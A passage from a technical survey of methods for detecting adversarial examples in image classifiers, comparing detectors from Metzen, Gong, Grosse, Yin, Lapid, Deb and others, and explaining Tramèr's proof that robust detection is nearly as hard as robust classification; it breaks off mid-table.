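In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead give the detector the activity of the whole classifier. They turn this activity into a graph, with units as nodes and the classifier's weights on the connections, and train a second network to classify the graphs. With a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, detectors trained and tested on a single attack caught 89% to 99% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 1%.

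They also trained on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's gradients, and tested on black-box attacks, which don't, then swapped the two groups. Accuracy on the unseen attacks was between 96.67% and 100%. These results are far better than any in the 2017 table, but the test was much easier because the attacks could change each value by up to 0.3 of the full range. That is about 76 brightness levels, or 19 times the largest L∞ change Metzen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

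The cross-attack test also seems to have been small. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 clean and 30 attacked images, and one false alarm in 30 clean images is compatible with an underlying false positive rate from about 0.1% to 17%. Building the graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, so for now the method is better suited to investigating attacks afterwards than to screening images live.

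Ben Hmida and colleagues have not tested NeuroTrace against an attack designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. In Metzen and colleagues' 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced a fixed detector's accuracy to near chance, while a detector that they kept retraining as the attacks changed stayed above 70%. Later detectors were also trained against changing attacks, although there are limits to what any detector can achieve in the worst case.

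## A binary classifier on raw pixels

A detector that uses a classifier's inner layers requires access to them. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) tested a separate network that takes only the pixels as input, so it can be placed in front of an existing system without changing that system. It detected the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, but missed a version of the same attack with smaller perturbations.

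Gong and colleagues applied the basic method to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), with FGSM as the known attack. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier and the detector on test images.

| Dataset | Classifier, clean images | Classifier, FGSM images | Detector, clean images | Detector, FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
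| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports more precise rates for one CIFAR-10 detector, which had a detection rate of 99.97% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, or 4 of the 10,000 clean test images. In the earlier stream of a million images with 100 attacks, those rates would produce about 400 false alarms and 100 real ones, so one alarm in five would be real instead of one in a hundred.

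### The smallest change it notices

Gong and colleagues trained that CIFAR-10 detector on changes of size ε = 0.03, then tested it on changes of various sizes. These sizes are shown below in brightness levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε in the test | Brightness levels out of 255 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 100% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 7.7 | 99.97% |
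| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.30% |

Results on MNIST and SVHN were similar. The paper doesn't report how many of the images changed by 0.01 still fooled the classifier, but changes of about that size were effective in the Bosch experiments.

A reasonable guess is that the detector's score mostly reflects how much fine noise an image contains. It can't have learned to look for steps of exactly 0.03, or it would have missed the larger ones too. FGSM adds about the same amount of noise to every image, so all the attacked images in a test set would score on the same side of the threshold. That fits the paper's observation that detectors caught either nearly all the attacked images in a set or nearly none.

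A rough calculation supports this. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, the rates at ε = 0.03 imply that the average attacked image scores 6.8 standard deviations above the average clean one. If this gap grew in proportion to ε, the detector would catch about 14% of attacked images at ε = 0.01. If it grew with ε², as the energy of noise does, the detector would catch about 0.5%, which is close to the actual 0.3%. Real scores need not be normal, so this is only suggestive. Under the same assumptions of normality and equal spread, lowering the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate would raise detection at ε = 0.01 to only about 15%.

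*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) can detect attacks without any training by measuring noise, which it computes as the energy in an image's pixel-to-pixel brightness changes. It needs neither attack examples nor access to the protected model. PGD leaves less of this energy than FGSM, even though it fools the model more often. If the 2017 detector worked similarly, training it on FGSM prepared it for an unusually noisy attack.

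Gong and colleagues describe images made with a small ε as a superset of those made with a larger one. This is not literally true, because the two sets contain different images, but it is reasonable to suggest that a detector trained on the smallest change worth catching will also catch larger ones. They tested only one ε for training, however. The Bosch detector learned nothing from very small changes, which suggests that training can fail if the examples are too faint.

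### From FGSM to JSMA and back

A detector trained on FGSM did not work on JSMA, which alters only a few pixels, and one trained on JSMA did not work on FGSM. Gong and colleagues give no figures for these failures. Detectors did transfer between FGSM and its targeted variant, TGSM, which takes the same kind of step towards a chosen wrong label instead of away from the right one. Both attacks change the entire image by amounts of size ε, so a detector of fine noise should respond to both.

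A difference in total noise energy can't explain the FGSM detector's failure on JSMA. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives a total squared change of about 2.8, while switching just three values from 0 to 1 gives 3. The detector must have learned to rely on the noise being spread across the picture.

Gong and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of FGSM and JSMA images, and its accuracy was above 99% on both. So neither attack is hard to detect, and one network can learn to detect both. They didn't test the mixed detector on a third attack of a different kind, which would matter to someone who can't list every attack in advance.

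They explain this by arguing that attacks produce separate datasets, so FGSM and JSMA images are far apart in the way that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are. A model trained on one does badly on the other, while a model trained on both does well on both. The analogy fits their results, but any two unrelated patterns that a network can learn would give the same results. It is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Gong and colleagues mixed the FGSM direction with random directions orthogonal to it, and found adversarial images that a classifier trained to resist FGSM still got wrong. Those images vary gradually from one to the next, with no gap like the one between photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers.

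Later experiments tested more directly whether attacks can be told apart. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to identify the attack used on a CIFAR-10 image, or to recognise the image as clean. Given only the image, the network was right 57.5% of the time and recognised just 12% of clean images. Accuracy rose to 94.2% when the network also received the added noise as a second input. The attacks do leave different marks, but the marks are hard to detect in the image itself. Souri and colleagues also reached 94.2% with an estimate of the noise, which they obtained by training another network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracting the reconstruction from the input.

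Some attacks are easier to identify than others. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used a network to sort attacked CIFAR-10 images by attack. Among L₂ attacks, the network identified 97% to 99% of FGSM images, but only 48% to 83% of DeepFool images and 30% to 62% of Carlini–Wagner images, where guessing would give 33%. FGSM images were the easiest to tell apart from the rest, which makes FGSM a doubtful choice as the only training attack for a detector of this kind.

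But transfer also depends on what the detector measures. *FeatureLens*, which replaces raw pixels with a set of image features, averaged 95.22% accuracy on attacks outside its training data. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM was 99.8% accurate on PGD and 94.5% on TIPIM, its lowest score. If attacks differed as much as CIFAR-10 and SVHN do, changing the features shouldn't help this much.

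### An extra class inside the classifier

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues built the detector into the classifier in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They attacked a trained classifier, put all the attacked images into a new "adversarial" class, and trained a fresh model on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third attacked images. On MNIST, the new model put 0.5% of clean images in the adversarial class. Its accuracy on clean digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, down from 99.2% for the original. It detected at least 99.78% of FGSM images with ε of 0.2 or more, and 83.76% of JSMA images.

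Here transfer between the two attacks worked in only one direction. A model trained on JSMA caught 77% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and 99.6% at ε = 0.6, but a model trained on FGSM caught only 9.63% of JSMA images. The distance between two datasets is symmetric, so distance alone can't explain this result.

Some of the asymmetry may come from how Grosse and colleagues made their test images. They generally computed the attacks on the defended model, including its extra class. JSMA pushes an image towards a chosen class, and they always chose a real digit, so the attack also pushed the image away from the adversarial class. FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class, so the image can end up in the adversarial class. JSMA images computed on a substitute model without the extra class were easier to detect, at a rate of 97%. The detector of Gong and colleagues was a separate network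 that was not used to make the attacks, which could be one reason they saw no transfer in either direction.

### False alarms on altered clean images

Finally, Gong and colleagues attacked the detector itself. They applied a gradient attack, this time using the detector's gradients, to clean images and to images that FGSM had already altered. The detector still flagged all the FGSM images, as well as 99% to 100% of the altered clean ones. Gong and colleagues call the flagged clean images "false negatives" (they are false positives in the usual sense) and see no problem with them, since the goal is to block adversarial images.

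That is too generous, because the attack altered these images to raise the detector's error, not the protected classifier's, and the paper doesn't report how many of them the classifier got wrong. Every image that the classifier would have handled correctly is a false alarm, and an attacker can produce such images at will. Enough false alarms would lead the operators to ignore the detector. In the partly autonomous machine that Metzen and colleagues had in mind, a single false alarm could shut down autonomous operation.

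If the detector responds to fine noise, it could also flag an unaltered photograph that is grainy from poor light. Gong and colleagues didn't test ordinary noise, so their experiment can't show whether the detector responds to attacks specifically or to any fine noise.

The same doubt applies to the more encouraging result, because a second gradient step adds noise to an already noisy image, and a detector of noise would flag it even without any particular resistance to attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retrained both this detector and the extra-class model on a stronger attack. The retrained detectors caught about 98% of attacked images on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70%, with a 40% false positive rate. The paper also showed that an attacker who knew about either detector could evade it.

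### Testing batches of images

Grosse and colleagues also tried a method that trains no detector. It takes a batch of incoming images and a batch of clean ones and tests whether both could have come from the same source. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which relies on a function k that measures how similar two images are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

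Here x and x′ are different clean images, and y and y′ are different incoming ones. If both batches come from the same source, images are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. Resampling shows how large the MMD gets by chance, and the system raises an alarm if the actual value is in the top 5% of the resampled values, so about 5% of clean batches cause a false alarm.

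On MNIST, the test succeeded in all 200 trials with batches of 50 FGSM images. It needed batches of 100 for JSMA, which changed only about 20 pixels per image. It did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel, even with batches of 500.

The batch test can't work on a single image because one y gives no pair (y, y′), which leaves the formula without its middle term. The first term involves only clean images, so the result depends on the new image only through its average similarity to the clean ones. This similarity measures how unusual the image is. The test therefore becomes a clean-only detector, with the same trouble with unusual clean images. Grosse and colleagues tried the test on single images, along with other simple outlier rules, and found that many of these methods performed poorly with so many dimensions.

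Large batches help because differences between individual images average out, while a shift they share does not. Suppose an attack raises some measurement by 0.3 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5%, a test on one image would catch the attack about 9% of the time. The average over 100 images varies a tenth as much, so testing that average would catch the attack about 91% of the time. However, the test wouldn't identify which images in the batch were attacked.

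A batch can also differ from the clean data without containing adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 for unaltered MNIST images and 0.603 for FGSM images at ε = 0.275. Harmless blurring gave 1.021, and reducing the resolution gave 2.159.

Batch tests have since become much more sensitive. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) measures how widely a batch spreads out in the classifier's feature space, and how much each image's features move when random noise is added to its pixels. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, an older MMD test detected 83% of batches of 50 attacked images but only 29% of batches of 10. The new test detected every batch of either size.

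The batch test works poorly when most of the batch is clean. The detection rate was 90% when 20 of the 50 images were attacked and 35% when 10 were. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, about one in 200 batches of 50 contains an attacked image, and almost all of those contain just one. A batch test is therefore better suited to detecting a burst of attacks than an isolated one. Zhou and colleagues present it as a companion to single-image detectors, which can then search a suspicious batch for the attacked images.

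## GAN discriminators and training against generated attacks

Metzen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues mostly trained their detectors on a fixed set of attacked images, made in advance with a known attack. A GAN instead fills the adversarial class with images that its generator makes from random numbers. Other methods recompute the attacks throughout training or train a generator to produce many different attacks.

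### Generated fakes in place of attacks

An ideal GAN discriminator compares how common an image is among real images with how common it is among the generator's current fakes. If the generator became perfect, the discriminator would output 0.5 for every image. Using this discriminator to detect attacks therefore depends on the fakes having flaws, and on attacked images sharing enough of those flaws to get low scores.

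*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* tested GAN discriminators as detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The GANs trained only on clean images. A high discriminator score means that an image looks real, and attacked images tended to score lower than clean ones for all five attacks on all four datasets. Images from the attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy most tended to score lowest.

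The paper's only evidence is plots of the scores, and it reports no detection rates or false positive rates. Two sets of scores can have different averages and still overlap heavily. Some clean CIFAR-10 images with odd patches and artefacts also scored low. The paper acknowledges that a discriminator may give high scores in regions with no training images, real or fake. An attack that produced images in such a region would go undetected.

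Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) argue in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* that an ordinary GAN's discriminator often can't detect changes as small as those in adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, f-AnoGAN, an existing GAN-based detector that ignores class labels, detected an average of 28% to 29% of adversarial images across false positive rates below 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. These averages are the area under the ROC curve over that range, divided by 0.2.

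The two findings are compatible. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an average detection rate of 28% means that the mean scores of clean and attacked images differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A gap of that size would be easy to see in a plot but too small for reliable detection. The comparison is indirect, because f-AnoGAN uses the generator as well as the discriminator.

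### Checking the image against its predicted class

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to use the protected classifier's answer. They train a GAN whose generator makes images of a requested class, and whose discriminator has two outputs. D(x) is the probability that image x is real, and p(c | x) is the probability that it belongs to class c. If the protected classifier assigns x to class ĉ, the score is

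S(x) = log D(x) + log p(ĉ | x)

and the detector flags the image if S(x) is too low. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog. The altered picture may look real enough to get a high D(x), but the discriminator should still give "dog" a low probability. The method is therefore partly a comparison between two classifiers, only one of which the attacker tried to fool.

The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. The high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack makes the classifier assign at least 90% confidence to the wrong answer. The SID detector needs attack examples for training, so Wang and colleagues trained it on FGSM to test it on Carlini–Wagner, and on Carlini–Wagner to test it on FGSM. ADA models the clean data in several of the classifier's inner layers.

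| Detector | Attack examples in training | Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | None | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| SID | A different attack | 74% | 71% | 69% |
| ADA | None | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Class-conditional discriminator | None | 94% | 95% | 91% |

The class-conditional discriminator, trained without attack examples, did better than SID trained on examples of the wrong attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its average rates fell to between 75% and 79%, but were still higher than those of the other four detectors tested.

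Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for the two terms of the score, so the real-or-fake output may contribute little. The discriminator's class output was still correct for 82% to 84% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the detector caught.

The published false positive rates cover only clean test images that the classifier labelled correctly. A clean image of a dog that the classifier mistakes for a cat would probably fail the class check too, and the classifier mislabelled 39% of clean images on Tiny-ImageNet. Flagging these mistakes may be useful, but the system would raise more alarms in practice than the published rates imply.

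The discriminator takes 0.002 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues also tried searching for the image closest to each input that the generator could produce, and flagging inputs with no close match. This took 12.9 seconds per image and did about as well as guessing on CIFAR-10, because the generator reproduced even clean images badly.

### One discriminator for each digit

Smutny (2025) trained a separate GAN for each MNIST digit on 1,000 images of that digit. The aim was to screen images from unknown sources, some of which might have wrong labels or hidden alterations, before using them to train a classifier.

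To test for wrong labels, Smutny gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of other digits. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated 0s from the other digits, but the one for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s. It was trained on real 4s and imitations of 4s, so its training didn't determine how it should score a real 1. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their discriminator on labeled images from all the classes together.

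The test for alterations used 2,000 images of the right digit, half of them altered. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of a separate set of clean images, and every discriminator then caught all the altered images once ε reached 0.2 or 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are large changes of about 51 to 77 brightness levels out of 255. With the original threshold of zero, the discriminators caught almost no altered images when ε was below 0.1.

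A threshold at the average clean score flags about half of all clean images if the scores are spread evenly around it. Smutny accepts a steady number of false positives because each leads only to a manual check or a discarded training image. That may be reasonable when images are plentiful and nobody needs an immediate answer, but not for screening a live stream.

### A clean-only detector without a GAN

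*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. A fixed network, the teacher, turns each image into features, and ten smaller networks, the students, learn to reproduce those features. The students train only on clean images, with no second class. The teacher has the same design as the protected classifier, so an attack on the classifier should also disturb the teacher's features. The students were not trained to reproduce the disturbed features and should get them wrong.

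For each image, Rojas measures the students' average squared error e and how much they disagree with one another, v. The score is

(e − mean of e) / (standard deviation of e) + (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v)

where the means and standard deviations come from clean validation images. The students differ in design from the teacher because identical networks might learn to match it on attacked images too. Although the training used only clean images, Rojas chose the best version of each detector with the help of FGSM images, so known attacks did play a small part.

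The comparison used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and included Wang and colleagues' discriminator and two detectors that need attack examples. The student networks did best on two of the four datasets and about as well as the others against large changes on the remaining two. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the student networks remained effective on two datasets, and every detector failed on the other two. A method that uses no generated fakes can therefore match or beat the GAN results.

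### Recomputing the attack as the detector learns

Metzen and colleagues had already retrained a detector against changing attacks. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) train a detector against the worst change to an image that they can find within a set limit. The method later became known as GAT (generative adversarial training).

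GAT relies on a simple observation. If an attack has succeeded and the classifier answers "cat", the original image was not a cat. The detection problem therefore splits into one problem per class, and GAT trains a separate discriminator for each. Training the discriminator hₖ for class k works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of clean images from class k and from the other classes.
2. Leave the images of class k alone. Alter each of the others, within the limit ε, to make hₖ score it as highly as possible. PGD does this with the gradients of the current hₖ.
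3. Adjust hₖ to give the clean images of class k high scores and the altered images low ones.
4. Repeat with new images and newly computed changes.

As a formula, training chooses the weights of hₖ to minimise

average over x outside k of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in k of L(hₖ(x), 1)

where L is the cross-entropy for one image, and 1 means a clean member of class k. Strictly, the only changes that matter are those that also make the classifier answer k. Yin and colleagues drop that condition. This gives the attacker more options, so the maximum can only go up, and a detector that keeps the new loss low also keeps the original one low. It also means that training doesn't involve the protected classifier.

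At test time, the classifier labels the image, and the system scores the image with the discriminator for that label. If the label is "cat", the system uses only the cat discriminator and flags the image if the score is below the threshold.

This training addresses a weakness of the FGSM detector that Gong and colleagues tested, which missed changes smaller than those it was trained on. A limit of 8 brightness levels includes every change allowed by a limit of 2, so a detector that can detect the worst change within 8 levels will also detect any smaller one, whatever algorithm produced it. Consistent with this, the CIFAR-10 airplane discriminator, trained with a limit of 8, had an AUC of 0.923 at that limit and 0.984 at a limit of 2.

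Its AUC was also 0.981 against an L₂ attack limited to a norm of 80, the largest norm Metzen and colleagues used. On MNIST, Yin and colleagues tested the discriminators for 0 and 1 against two sizes of L∞ attack and two of L₂ attack. Each discriminator had trained on one of these four attacks, and the lowest AUC in any test was 0.964.

Those attacks targeted the discriminators directly. When an attack on MNIST targeted only the classifier, the full system detected it perfectly at an ε of 0.3. Other results varied with the dataset:

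| Dataset | Largest change allowed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 of the full range | 0.994 to above 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2 levels | 0.950 to 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8 levels | 0.789 to 0.955 |
| ImageNet, dogs only | about 5 levels | 0.97 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are probably slightly high, because Yin and colleagues picked the best version of each discriminator using the test images.

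The argument about smaller changes holds only if training finds the worst change, which PGD can fail to do. Yin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 discriminator with PGD steps of 1 level and a limit of 2. Its AUC was 0.997 against an attack with the same limit and steps of 0.5, but 0.885 against one with steps of 0.1. Training with steps of 0.5 gave an AUC of about 0.99 against both. A detector can therefore overfit to the way an algorithm makes attack images, even when it is trained on new ones in every batch.

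The main drawback is computing time. Each class needs its own network, and a version that used only the discriminators, without the original classifier, ran about ten times slower than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. This would be a serious obstacle for ImageNet, which has 1,000. A higher limit also made the discriminators slightly worse at telling unaltered images of different classes apart. The airplane discriminator's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.991 with a limit of 8 levels, but didn't fall with a limit of 2.

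### Retraining a single detector

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) describes RADAR, which uses one detector for all classes and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector first learns to recognise images made with ordinary PGD attacks. It then trains for 20 more passes through the data, during which the system alters copies of each batch of clean images to fool both the classifier and the current version of the detector.

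Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Before retraining, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 on PGD. Against attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the average AUC was 0.13 or less on each dataset. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the detectors usually rated attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. Retraining raised the average to 0.98 or 0.99. AUC on plain PGD stayed high, although one ImageNet detector fell from 1.00 to 0.95.

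With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, at most 6% of the attacks aimed at both models got through. Lapid and colleagues say there is no trade-off with accuracy on clean images because the classifier stays the same, but this doesn't account for the 5% of clean images that are wrongly flagged.

One result suggests that these success rates are lower than a stronger attack would achieve. Smaller changes were harder to detect, and at some sizes up to 17% of attacks got through. An attacker who may change each value by up to 16 levels can also choose a smaller change, so the best attack at that limit must succeed at least as often as any attack at a lower limit. The attack in these tests evidently did not find the best changes.

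The step size may be part of the reason. RADAR's attack used steps of 0.03, nearly half its perturbation limit of about 0.063. Yin and colleagues' fragile discriminator was trained with steps of exactly half the limit. Testing RADAR with much smaller steps would show whether it has the same weakness.

Both methods also define the attacks they cover by a limit on the size of the change to the image. RADAR's tests used only L∞ attacks, and GAT's used L∞ and L₂. Neither set of tests included patch attacks or attacks that warp the image.

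### A generator that produces varied attacks

*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) did include such an attack. Its detector protects face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attacks alter a photograph so that it no longer matches others of the same face.

FaceGuard trains a generator alongside the detector. The generator takes a real face x and a list of random numbers z, and outputs a change G(x, z) to add to the face. Training pushes the generator to do four things:

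- stop FaceNet, a face recognition model, from matching the altered face to the original;
- keep the change small;
- make the result look real to a separate GAN discriminator;
- produce different changes from different random numbers, by keeping ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ large.

The detector learns to separate real faces from the generator's current output. The generator is trained to fool the GAN discriminator, but not the detector.

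Deb and colleagues tested the detector on six attacks that were not in its training data, aimed at a different recognition model, ArcFace. The test set had 9,164 real faces and the same number of attacked faces for each attack. Accuracy averaged 99.81% on this set, and 98.73% and 99.35% on two other collections of faces. In the main test, the detector wrongly flagged 28 real faces, a false positive rate of 0.3%, and missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked ones. GFLM, the attack that warps the face, accounted for 44 of the 46 misses, although the detector still caught 99.5% of GFLM images.

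For comparison, the FaceGuard paper includes a detector trained on all six attacks. The table compares this detector with several variants of FaceGuard on AdvFaces, the attack that fooled ArcFace most often.

| Source of the attacked faces in training | Accuracy on AdvFaces |
|---|---|
| The six known attacks, including AdvFaces | 91.72% |
| Generator, without the push for variety | 95.42% |
| Generator, with the push for variety | 99.84% |
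| Finished generator, with the detector trained afterwards | 52.01% |
| Generator that also tries to fool the detector | 50.00% |

The detector trained on AdvFaces was worse at detecting AdvFaces attacks than one that had never seen them. This is the best evidence so far that variety in the training attacks can make up for not knowing the attack in advance. Most of the useful variety seems to come from the generator changing as it trains. A fully trained generator still produces different perturbations from different random inputs, but a detector trained only on its output did barely better than guessing.

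The last row fits GAN theory, in which a successful generator drives the discriminator's output to 0.5. In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) found that their GAN's discriminator gave about 0.5 to every face, altered or not. However, some altered faces had visible artefacts, and removing the discriminator barely affected how often the generator fooled the recognition model, so the discriminator had probably learned very little.

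FaceGuard also makes false alarms less harmful by sending flagged faces to another network, rather than rejecting them. That network tries to remove the alteration. With this system in place, ArcFace matched 99.81% of real pairs, compared with 99.82% without it. For attacked faces, the match rate rose from 34.27% to 77.46%.

Some of the test attacks were fairly easy to detect. GFLM and SemanticAdv, which changes features of the face, altered the photographs much more than the other four attacks, by a standard measure of similarity. They were also the least effective, since ArcFace still matched about 70% of the altered faces. The results on PGD and AdvFaces are more informative because those attacks changed the photographs less and cut the match rate to 5% and 0.2%, respectively.

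## A proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Developers retrain some detectors against changing attacks so that they catch every change to an image up to a set size. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, building such a detector is as hard as building a classifier that labels images correctly despite any change up to half that size. Many researchers had thought detection was easier because a detector only has to flag an altered image, without finding its correct label.

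### Robust risk, with and without a reject option

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of images that an attacker could make it get wrong:

robust risk = share of images x, with true label y, for which some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y

The distance d can be L∞, L₂ or another metric, and x̂ can be x itself. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk.

A detector gives the system a further possible answer, "reject". The robust risk with rejection counts an image x as an error if either of these is true:

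- the system rejects or mislabels x itself;
- the system accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it the wrong label.

Here, "system" means the classifier and detector together, which Tramèr calls a detector. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error but rejecting an attacked one does not, so a system that rejected every image would have a risk of 100%.

The option to reject images can help. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.5. The attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label that grey image correctly for every original. A system with the option to reject only has to reject grey images. The theorem limits this advantage to a factor of two in the size of the attacker's change.

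### The construction and the proof

Suppose a system has an error rate of α on clean images and a robust risk with rejection of β at distance ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects, with a clean error rate of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts it, return the system's label.
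2. If the system rejects x̂, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

If the system is robust on a clean image x, it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, it labels x̂ correctly, because x̂ is within ε of x.

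If the system rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search might find some other accepted image, x′, first. The triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. The system accepted x′, so the label it gave x′ must be correct. The new classifier therefore withstands changes up to ε/2 on every image where the system withstood changes up to ε.

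Tramèr points out that the same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender uses the codewords 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise flips some of the digits. One or two flips never turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can also correct a single error, because 001 is one flip from 000 but two from 111. But if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver will wrongly correct it to 111, so the code can correct only one error. In the theorem, clean images take the place of codewords and the attack takes the place of noise.

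The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. If ε/2 is 4 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A search guided by gradients would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted images, and the proof depends on finding one.

### From a robust classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. Suppose a classifier has a robust risk of β at distance ε/2. If the classifier is modified to reject any input that it labels differently from some image within ε/2 of that input, its robust risk with rejection is at most β at distance ε.

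Suppose the classifier is robust at x, and the system accepts x̂, an attacked version of x up to ε away. The proof uses the image halfway between them, which is within ε/2 of both. This image has the correct label because the classifier is robust at x. It also has the same label as x̂, because the system would otherwise have rejected x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore correct.

This system also rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a boundary between classes, and such false alarms can be common in practice. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors that use a related principle and are fast enough to run. For L₂ changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one of them flagged 93.6% of clean images. Training the protected classifier to resist attacks cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still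 caught at least 99% of adversarial examples. The more robust classifier made a better detector possible, as the theorem would suggest.

### Why it matters that the training data stay the same

Tramèr's construction uses the trained system unchanged and adds computation only when it labels an image. It needs no extra training data, which robust classifiers seem to lack. Tramèr argues that this makes the result significant, even though the robust classifier takes an astronomically long time to run and unlimited computation makes many problems easy.

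For an artificial task with Gaussian data, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training set, but it still misclassifies new attacked images. If robustness is limited by data rather than computation, a slow classifier that was far more robust without more data would still be a breakthrough.

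This part of the argument isn't proved, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether slow classifiers could be much more robust. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, have since proved that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a specially built task in which a question can have many valid answers, so it doesn't establish the same for image classifiers. They also describe a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra computation on each incoming image. None of these defences improved on fixed ones once the attacks took the extra computation into account.

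Because the construction preserves training data and clean accuracy, some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For some tasks, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy at a certain distance, so no detector can have both at twice that distance. Limits that depend on computing time don't carry over, because the constructed classifier is very slow.

### Checking the claims of 14 detectors

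The theorem can be used to judge whether a detector's claimed results are believable. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy with rejection for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, then there is a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4 levels.

Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate on clean images. This sum can overstate the robust risk, because one image may count more than once, so the method may understate how much robustness the detectors' papers claim.

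For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier more robust than the best then known, usually by a wide margin. Four of those 12 are familiar from earlier sections:

| Detector | Test | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞, ε = 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
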